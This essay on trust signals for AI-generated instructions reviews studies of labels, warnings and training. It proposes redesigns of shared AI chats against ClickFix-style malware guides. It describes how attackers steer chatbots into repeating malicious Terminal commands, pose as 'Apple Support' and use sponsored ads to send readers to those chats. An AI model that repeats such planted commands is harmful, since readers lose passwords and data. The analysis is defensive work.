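Here p is the chance that a headline is true before anyone looks for a tag, and k is the share of headlines that the fact-checkers examine. If p is 50% and k is 75%, a headline without a "FALSE" tag has an 80% chance of being true. That was the correct figure in the second experiment, where each person in the group with only "FALSE" tags saw 16 true headlines and 4 false ones without tags. If fact-checkers examine only 10% of headlines, the chance rises to just 53%. If they also tag true headlines as "TRUE", an untagged headline is one they haven't checked, and its chance of being true stays at 50%.

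So readers weren't foolish to trust untagged headlines more. The trouble is that the false headlines the fact-checkers missed got the benefit too. Partial tagging reduces the sharing of false headlines overall only if the tags cover enough of them:

share tagged × fall for tagged headlines > share untagged × rise for untagged headlines

In the second experiment, the fall for tagged headlines was 13.7 points and the rise for untagged ones was 6.4, so tags would have to cover at least 32% of false headlines for the falls to outweigh the rises. The real threshold is probably lower, since readers who know that few headlines get checked should infer less from a missing tag.

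AI labels on some images can also increase belief in unlabelled images. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six of them with AI-generated or altered images. When three of those six were labelled, belief that the events in them had happened fell by about 0.27 standard deviations, and belief in the unlabelled images rose by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same in two experiments with 11,044 people in total, and its labels also reduced belief in true claims.

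A spillover can also go the other way. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Telling people that an AI wrote a profile lowered their trust in it only when they believed the set included both human and AI profiles.

AI platforms have all the conditions for implied verification. Someone who knows that Claude's artifacts are labeled as unverified might reasonably infer that the provider wrote a page without that label. No experiment seems to have tested this with instructions from an AI.

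### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed records attached to a file that show its origin and edits. They should be more useful than a plain "AI-generated" label because they give details readers can evaluate. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) had 595 people in the US and UK rate pictures and videos in an imitation Twitter feed, then rate them again with the records available.

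The records worked well on composites, which are deceptive images made by combining several pictures. Belief in the accompanying claims fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale, and trust fell by about 0.7. Everyone saw the plain feed first, so looking a second time may explain some of the change, but probably not much of it.

In about half the feeds, some records appeared as incomplete or invalid, and people took this to mean that the picture itself was faulty.

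| State of the record | Change in trust, accurate posts | Change in belief, accurate posts | Change in belief, misleading posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.57 |

An invalid record reduced belief in accurate posts about twice as much as belief in misleading ones. Each record state appeared on only a few posts, so the exact numbers reflect those posts as much as the records. One comparison avoids this problem by using the same genuine news article, which people trusted 0.48 points less with an incomplete record than with a normal one.

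Feng and colleagues also found a small implied truth effect. People trusted the same posts with normal records 0.08 points more when other posts in the feed had faulty records than when every record in the feed was normal.

Feng and colleagues expect that while adoption is patchy, many records will be incomplete or invalid for ordinary reasons rather than because of tampering. If they are right, treating broken records as suspicious will mostly produce false alarms, which was also the problem with browser warnings.

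### Warnings that interrupt

The notices described so far were passive, meaning people could carry on without responding. An interruptive warning blocks the task until the person makes a choice. The full-page warning in the 2007 bank study was interruptive, and it stopped far more customers than the missing picture had.

*Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) compared five versions of the invalid-certificate warning that a browser shows when it can't confirm a site's identity. Three came from browsers of the time, and the researchers designed the other two. They assigned 20 people to each warning and asked all 100 to look up information on their own bank's website and in a university library catalogue.

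| Warning | Continued to the library | Continued to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 95% | 90% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 100% | 90% |
| Firefox 3 | 60% | 55% |
| New design, one page | 80% | 45% |
| New design, several pages | 95% | 60% |

The Firefox 3 warning stopped many people, but about as often at the library site as at the bank site. Getting past it took several steps, and some people mistook it for an ordinary error page. Trust was better calibrated with the new one-page warning. Most people continued to the library site, where they had little to lose, and fewer continued to their bank's site, although 45% still took that risk.

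Warnings looked more effective in field data. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's certificate warnings, but 70% of Chrome's. The data can't show which sites were dangerous, so many of those who continued may have been right to. Still, the rates vary too much to support a general claim that people ignore warnings.

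An interruption has an advantage over a universal label if software shows it only when something looks dangerous. The software has then already partly separated safe cases from unsafe ones, and the person only has to heed the warning.

### Habituation and false alarms

One reason people stop responding to warnings is habituation, a weaker response to something seen repeatedly. It can happen even if every warning is correct. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing, but it dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing. Looking at pictures in a scanner is very different from deciding whether to open a website, so these results may not show how people respond to warnings while browsing.

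People who have seen many false alarms reasonably expect the next warning to be false too. Certificate warnings, for example, often appeared because a site's owner had let a certificate expire or had set up the server badly. Someone who had clicked through a hundred of them without harm had good evidence that the next one was harmless.

When harmful commands are rare, it is hard to keep false alarms from outnumbering correct warnings. Suppose people paste 10,000 commands, 10 of which are harmful. A detector that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless commands produces about 509 warnings, of which fewer than 2% are correct. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless commands, it would produce about 19 warnings, and nearly half would be correct. Reducing false alarms that far would probably improve the warning more than any change to its wording.

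Firefox 2 showed browser warnings in a small dialog box whose default button let people continue. Later warnings fill the page, use plainer language and make leaving the obvious choice. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) tested a redesign for Chrome that highlighted the safe option and moved the option to continue to a less prominent link. The share of people who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The team also wanted people to understand the danger, but acknowledged that it had failed to achieve this.

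A well-designed warning can change what people do without teaching them anything. That is fine if the warning is right, but a false warning makes people leave a harmless site for a reason they don't understand.

### Warnings when someone pastes a command

The victim in the disk-space case saw no warning before the command ran. A natural time to show one would be when the reader pastes the command, after they have decided to trust the page but before any harm occurs. Firefox and Chrome already do something similar in their developer consoles, where newcomers must type "allow pasting" before they can paste code.

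No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether a warning at the moment of copying or pasting stops people from running harmful commands from AI pages. The browser results suggest that it could, if it appeared rarely enough. But people who see a certificate warning usually have no instructions for getting past it, whereas an attacker who writes a step-by-step guide can tell readers in advance that a warning will appear and that it is normal. A proper test would therefore include instructions that explain the warning away.

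Huntress recommends that businesses restrict scripts that run from the clipboard and allow only approved applications. These measures don't depend on anybody's judgment, so they don't weaken as people get used to warnings. Huntress reports no measurements of how well they work, and they are of little use to someone at home who controls their own computer.

### Training

Huntress also advises companies to train staff to recognise ClickFix, again without testing whether this works. The evidence on similar training is mixed at best. *Debiasing the Influence of Demographic and Appearance Cues in Social Engineering* (2025) notes that some studies find significant improvements after training, while others find that the gains fade quickly or are negligible in practice. Its own experiment used role-taking to try to make people more aware of how a scammer's appearance and background sway them, but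 the results were negative.

The largest recent trial also found little benefit from training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. People who received training after falling for a message failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than people who received none. Having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference. Most people spent very little time on the training material, so the results are better evidence of how well training works as companies deliver it than of what an attentive person could learn.

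The computer science students who earned course credit for catching fake login pages did much better, but few people have such a reason to stay alert while fixing a laptop.

Training against phishing emails may also not prepare people for the way these attacks arrive. Maharaj reports that in Push Security's data, people reach ClickFix pages through search results rather than email in four cases out of five. A short rule such as "never paste a command you found through a search" would cover most of these cases, and is easier to apply than reading a web address correctly. But Maharaj observes that AI tools have made installation by pasted command normal for people who can't tell a legitimate command from a malicious one. Following the rule strictly would mean ignoring some genuine installation guides, and making exceptions for them would require people to judge which pages are genuine.

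## How should an AI assistant show where an instruction came from?

A label that appears on every AI answer can't help readers tell good answers from bad ones, and a warning can appear only once software has recognised a danger. For the many instructions in between, a reader needs facts about the instruction itself:

- who wrote the words (the model, the provider's staff or another user)
- whether a person steered the model with prompts or hidden instructions, or cut part of the conversation
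- which outside pages the instruction comes from
- what anyone has checked, such as whether the command does what the text promises

A reader usually needs more than one of these facts. ChatGPT did write the fake guide to installing Atlas, but knowing that wouldn't have protected a reader who didn't also know that a stranger had chosen the prompts and tidied up the result. When attackers plant a bad download link in search results that a model reads, nobody has steered the conversation, and the problem is in the sources.

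An instruction can also be harmful even when its origin is proven. If a signature had correctly shown that ChatGPT produced the disk-space command in December 2025, the command would still have installed a password stealer. Origin is good evidence of safety only if harmful instructions rarely have the same origin. Proof that OpenAI's support staff wrote an instruction would be good evidence as long as attackers couldn't publish in the staff's name. Proof that ChatGPT wrote it is not good evidence, because anyone can get ChatGPT to write something and then publish it.

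### A separate domain for what users publish

Providers could move shared chats and artifacts to a second domain, so that readers could again tell from the address whether a provider published a page or only hosts it. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, already keeps its own pages on github.com and its users' websites on github.io.

The second domain would have to be a different registrable domain, not just a new prefix on the old one. Maharaj mentions phishing pages at more than 100 addresses on Microsoft's Azure storage service, all of which benefited from the reputation of Microsoft's domain.

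A separate domain for user pages would help filters and employers most. A company could block that domain without blocking its staff from the assistant, and a search engine could apply stricter rules to ads that lead there. But attackers can still do a lot of harm from a separate domain. Maharaj also describes a phishing operation that ran for four years on GitHub's user domain and another hosting service, and compromised more than 500 organisations.

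Readers would gain less, because most people in Thompson and colleagues' survey mistook a tinyurl.com address for Google. If the new domain included the provider's brand, many would probably think it was an official site, and they would find it harder to rule out look-alikes, as with the Royal Bank of Scotland's rbsdigital.com. A domain without the brand would be clearer but would make honest shared chats look suspicious.

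### Naming the person who shared the chat

A name helps only if somebody has checked it, as the "Apple Support" chats showed. Checking names is slow, and a checked name can still mislead. Thompson and colleagues describe a researcher who registered a company called "Identity Verified" and obtained an Extended Validation certificate for it. Browsers would have displayed "Identity Verified" beside the address as the verified name of the site's owner.

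Real names would also discourage sharing. Someone may be happy to publish a useful chat about a medical bill or a difficult manager, but not under their own name.

For most readers, the sharer's role matters more than their name. A label such as "A Claude user published this chat. Anthropic did not write or check it" would correct the main mistake without identifying anyone. Providers could also refuse display names that contain "Support", "Official" or a well-known brand. Attackers would look for spellings that get past the filter, but they would lose the most convincing names.

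### A part of the screen that a page can't draw on

Any notice on a page is weak if an attacker can draw a more reassuring one next to it. Browsers deal with this by not letting pages draw in the strip at the top of the window, which includes the address bar. This protects people only if they know where the strip ends.

In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007), 27 people judged whether 12 web pages in Internet Explorer 7 were real or fraudulent. Some of the pages contained a picture-in-picture attack, an imitation of an entire browser window that seemed to show the real site of PayPal or the Bank of the West. The imitation had its own address bar, a padlock that opened false certificate details, and a false phishing filter that reported nothing suspicious. People could drag the imitation window, but only within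 the page that contained it.

Participants judged these imitations legitimate 63% of the time, whether or not the fake window's colours matched the computer's real windows. Only three of the 27 participants caught every imitation. Two of them had tried features that the researchers hadn't built into the fake windows, and the third refused to trust any pop-up window, so none seems to have relied on the real address bar. All the participants knew that some pages would be fraudulent, so people who aren't looking for fakes would probably do worse.

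The fake outage notice on chatgpt.com was a similar trick. OpenAI controlled the strip with the "Show code" button and the attacker controlled everything below it, but visitors had to know that already. A provider could make the boundary clearer with a strip that stays in view as people scroll and can't be covered by user content. An attacker could still draw a second strip underneath, so the design also has to make a second strip look wrong.

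Hosfelt, Outlaw and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, compared ways to do that in virtual reality, where a web page can fill everything the wearer sees. They wanted people to know when the browser itself was asking whether to follow a link. Nine people tried mock-ups of three designs:

- **Logo:** a logo always floats at the wearer's feet or overhead and moves to eye level when the browser asks a question. If a page draws its own copy, two logos are visible at once.
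- **Agent:** a character that the wearer can customise appears with the question. A page doesn't know what it looks like.
- **Sigil:** this works like the agent, but with a random symbol that the wearer can't change.

Participants rated how likely they were to continue, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

| Design | Genuine | Most successful imitation | Obvious imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 4.33 | 1.56 (extra logo at the feet) | 1.22 (extra logo overhead) |
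| Agent | 3.67 | 2.78 (wrong colour) | 1.67 (wrong character) |
| Sigil | 4.13 | 2.44 (wrong colour) | 1.11 (wrong symbol) |

Six of the nine participants liked the agent best, yet its wrong-coloured copy fooled four people. Two participants were more willing to continue with the copy than with the genuine agent. The logo was the least popular design and the hardest to fake. People check the logo by noticing two things in front of them, whereas checking the agent or the sigil requires them to remember something, as with the pictures that banks once displayed at login.

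A study of nine people who had just heard each design explained can't settle the matter. The wrong-coloured copies also make attacks look more effective than they would be, because an attacker would seldom guess the right shape unless there were few to choose from. Staikos (2007) argued in reply to the picture-in-picture study that only a customisable interface could get around such attacks. The results from these nine people are still a reason to doubt that, because people have to remember how they customised the interface.

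### Signed records, and what copying does to them

The Content Credentials discussed earlier follow a standard from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include AI companies, camera makers and news organisations. In outline, a record is made and used like this:

1. The software that creates or edits some content writes "assertions", which are statements about matters such as who made the content and which edits followed. One of them ties the record to that exact content.
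2. The software wraps the assertions in a "claim" and signs it with a secret cryptographic key.
3. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a "manifest", which normally travels inside the file.
4. The reader's software checks that the signature is valid, that the content still matches, and who signed.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust on the identity of the signer. A valid manifest from OpenAI would therefore show that OpenAI's software signed certain statements about a text's history, but a harmful shared chat could also have a valid manifest.

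Plain text is only a string of characters, so it has no separate place for a manifest as an image file does. The *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library, lists three methods from version 2.4 of the standard for storing a manifest: in a web page's code, in a comment in a program file, or in invisible characters in plain text.

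Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, explain how the invisible characters store the manifest. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 "variation selectors", which are invisible and normally adjust how the preceding character looks. A byte has 256 possible values, so each selector can represent one byte of the manifest. The selectors count as text, so they survive copying and pasting. Constable and Hadley object that this breaks Unicode's rules for those characters, and add that Unicode has abandoned several earlier schemes for hiding information in text. They grant that C2PA recommends placing the characters where they are unlikely to disrupt searching or display.

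The scheme works poorly for instructions because people who follow a shared chat tend to copy one line. If the manifest is at the end of the answer, it isn't copied. If it's inside the line, the copied text may no longer match what the provider signed, and the command window may treat the invisible characters as part of the command. Retyping the line loses the manifest. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that images can also lose their metadata when they are uploaded, resized or captured in a screenshot.

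A missing record would also mean very little. Most harmless text has none, and an attacker who doesn't want one can delete it.

### A source mark on each step

Readers carry out an answer one step at a time, so they should be able to see where each step came from. Suppose an answer about a full disk has four steps. Three come from Apple's support site, and the last is a command that the person who set up the chat typed into the prompt. A list of sources at the bottom would make the whole answer seem to come from Apple. Labels beside the steps could read "From Apple's support site", "Written by the model, no source" or "Copied from the user's message".

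The last of these marks would have exposed the "Apple Support" chats if Moonlock is right that Claude only repeated the attackers' text. Anthropic has both the prompt and the reply, so its software could compare them. Attackers could respond by giving Claude the command in pieces to assemble. The mark would then read "Written by the model, no source", which is less alarming but still doesn't suggest that Apple wrote the command.

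The provider's software has to draw the marks, because if the model writes them in its answer, whoever controls the prompt can ask for any mark they like. The software must also check that the source supports the step, since a genuine Apple page about storage might never mention the command. Language models can do much of this checking, but they make mistakes, and a wrong mark may be worse than none because it makes the step look checked.

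It's unclear how much the marks would change what people do. In the closest test, *PaperTrail*, showing evidence beside each claim didn't significantly change people's reliance on the answers.

### Checks when a command is about to run

By the time a reader pastes a command, another window may be covering the page and its identifying marks. Software can still check the command itself at several points.

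Before publishing a chat that contains a command, a provider could use its model to check whether the command is safe, and withhold the link if it isn't. When Moonlock and Kaspersky tried the attackers' instructions on Claude and ChatGPT, both models identified them as dangerous.

The operating system can check a command when it arrives in the command window. Some commands are easy to detect, such as those that download a program and run it immediately, or those that contain scrambled text to hide what they do. But many honest installation guides use commands that download and run a program, so programmers would soon learn to click past a check that stopped all of them. The check would also have to depend on where the program comes from.

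Even a good check can be wrong about what the download contains. Maharaj found that the site behind the fake outage notice showed real visitors a copy of OpenAI's download page, while a service that scans suspicious websites got a virtual-reality company's home page. But the text of the command is the same for every visitor, so a message could at least state what is certain: "This command downloads a program from a site you have not used before and runs it. The program will be able to read your files." Readers could act on that without knowing who wrote the instructions.

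### One shared chat, redesigned

A case investigated by Huntress is a good test of these ideas. A Mac user searched Google for Claude, clicked a sponsored result and reached a shared chat on claude.ai that posed as an installation guide from Apple Support. The user followed its instructions to paste a command into Terminal, the Mac's command window. The command installed malware that stole their browser cookies, stored passwords, Telegram sessions and keys to cloud services.

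The table follows that reader through a redesigned version.

| Stage | What the reader saw | What the redesign would show | Mistake it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search result | An ad with the real claude.ai domain | A separate domain for user pages, marked "Published by a Claude user" | Taking the ad for Anthropic's own |
| Top of the page | The name "Apple Support" | A strip that stays in view: "A Claude user published this chat. Anthropic did not write or check it" | Taking a display name for a verified author |
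| Conversation | A tidy guide | All the prompts, with a note wherever the user removed something | Taking the layout as proof that Claude gave the advice |
| Command | A box to copy from | "Copied from the user's message", and a link to Anthropic's own download page | Taking neat formatting for a tested step |
| Terminal | No warning | A pause that states what the command will download and from where | Taking silence for approval |

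The link to the official download may be the most useful item, because it gives readers what they came for. A notice that only raises doubts leaves them to choose between an uncertain page and no program, and most of the bank customers in 2007 finished their task anyway. Anthropic could add the link automatically to any shared chat about installing its own software, but it couldn't do this for every program.

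An attacker could get around most of the other features in the table. They could make the prompts look innocent and use the guide to tell readers to expect a pause in Terminal. They could also host the guide on a site with none of these features instead of claude.ai, but the ad would then have to show a less familiar domain.

No one has tested a page like this. A test would need harmless chats as well as harmful ones.

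### Badges, warnings or blocking?

Designers disagree about which of these tools to rely on. Some would improve positive indicators, so that people can recognise a genuine source. Their best argument is that a badge doesn't depend on anyone finding the attack first. Lists of dangerous sites are always incomplete, as Jackson and colleagues point out, and new malicious pages do their damage within hours or days. A verified identity also makes somebody accountable. To get an Extended Validation certificate, for example, a site's owner had to be a legally incorporated body with a registered office. Honest publishers also want a way to distinguish themselves from impostors.

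But each new badge gives attackers something else to imitate, and people seldom notice when a badge is missing. Jackson and colleagues also warned that a positive indicator misleads people when an attacker has hijacked a legitimate site. On an AI platform, the attacker doesn't need to hijack anything, because publishing there is a normal feature.

Others would remove the badges and warn only of danger, as Chrome did when it retired the padlock. Thompson and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt people when a site's identity looks suspicious, such as when its domain closely resembles a popular one. In the picture-in-picture study, look-alike domains fooled people 48% of the time without a warning and 11% with one, and nobody judged a page legitimate after the browser had blocked it.

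One drawback of this approach is false alarms. Another is that people may take the absence of a warning as approval. One group in the picture-in-picture study first read part of Internet Explorer's help file, which described both its phishing warnings and its green address bar for verified companies. They became more likely to accept both real and fake pages. Several expected every phishing page to trigger a warning, so they trusted the fakes that didn't.

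The remaining position is that platforms should block the harm themselves instead of relying on readers. Most people can't tell what a command does, even when a page describes its origin well. Providers can also see signs that readers can't, such as hundreds of near-identical chats from new accounts or a sudden rush of visitors from paid ads. Blocking also protects people who never read notices.

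Banning commands in public chats would reduce sharing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 of a platform's million public chats contain a command, and 50 of those are harmful. The ban would stop all 50, but it would also stop 19,950 harmless chats, many of them useful. If the platform blocked only chats that contain a command and receive visitors from ads, it might stop 40 harmful chats and 10 harmless ones, but miss the 10 harmful chats that spread in other ways. People whose chats were blocked by mistake would need a way to appeal, and attackers would move some of their pages elsewhere.

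The three positions conflict less than they seem to, because each suits a different amount of knowledge about a page. Blocking makes sense when a pattern is almost always harmful, and a warning makes sense when software has a specific reason for suspicion. When the platform knows only that a user published the page, it can say so plainly. Unlike a badge, that statement gives attackers no reason to forge it, but they would want to hide it, so it belongs in a part of the screen they can't control.

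### What the companies do now

Most of the effort so far has gone into images. OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to generated images since 2024. Images from ChatGPT, Codex and its developer service now also have a SynthID watermark, a pattern hidden in the image that Google's technology adds and detects. OpenAI runs a public page where people can check an image for these signals. Its June 2026 account of this work describes no equivalent for text.

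Google uses C2PA and SynthID too, and works with Apple and other companies on SynthID (Massin, 2026). *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) announced that Google would sign the EU's code on marking AI content, but warned that too many overlapping labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to get clear context. Google has an interest in lighter regulation, but the experiments on labels give this worry some support.

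Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code's section for providers, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). Apple was not among the 266 signatories on 18 November, but signing is voluntary, so this doesn't mean that Apple is breaking the law. Of these four companies, Anthropic still gives the clearest signal of who wrote a page, with a line on its artifacts that describes them as user-generated and unverified.

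### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets out when companies must disclose that AI is involved. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page describes the aim as helping people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI", among other things. The main duties that bear on instructions are these:

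- Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- Deployers, meaning those who put an AI system to use, must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

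Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The European Commission published the code of practice on 10 June and on 8 July found it an adequate way to comply. On 20 July it approved the content of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding and would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages.

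These rules barely apply to a pasted command. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists source code and short outputs among the content the guidelines exempt from marking. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) also exempts text of up to 200 tokens, about 150 words, from watermarking. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice, and a command leaves almost no room for one because changing a word usually breaks the command.

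The explanation around the command may be long enough for a watermark. But the code lets providers restrict their plain-text detectors to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, because the results can be unreliable, so a reader with a full disk might not be able to use one. Even if they could, they would learn only that AI wrote the text. The code encourages providers to record the name of the AI system and the company behind it, but doesn't require this. It also treats plain text as unable to hold metadata, although C2PA can embed it in invisible characters.

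The duty to label published text wouldn't fill the gap. It covers subjects such as politics and public health, and an attacker stealing passwords won't obey it. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) says that a platform isn't a deployer if it only spreads other people's AI content and has no authority over how they use the AI system.

The guidelines do require AI agents to disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they act. If a similar rule had covered custom versions of chatbots, people who opened "Plus 5.6" would have learned that it was working for another user, not for OpenAI.
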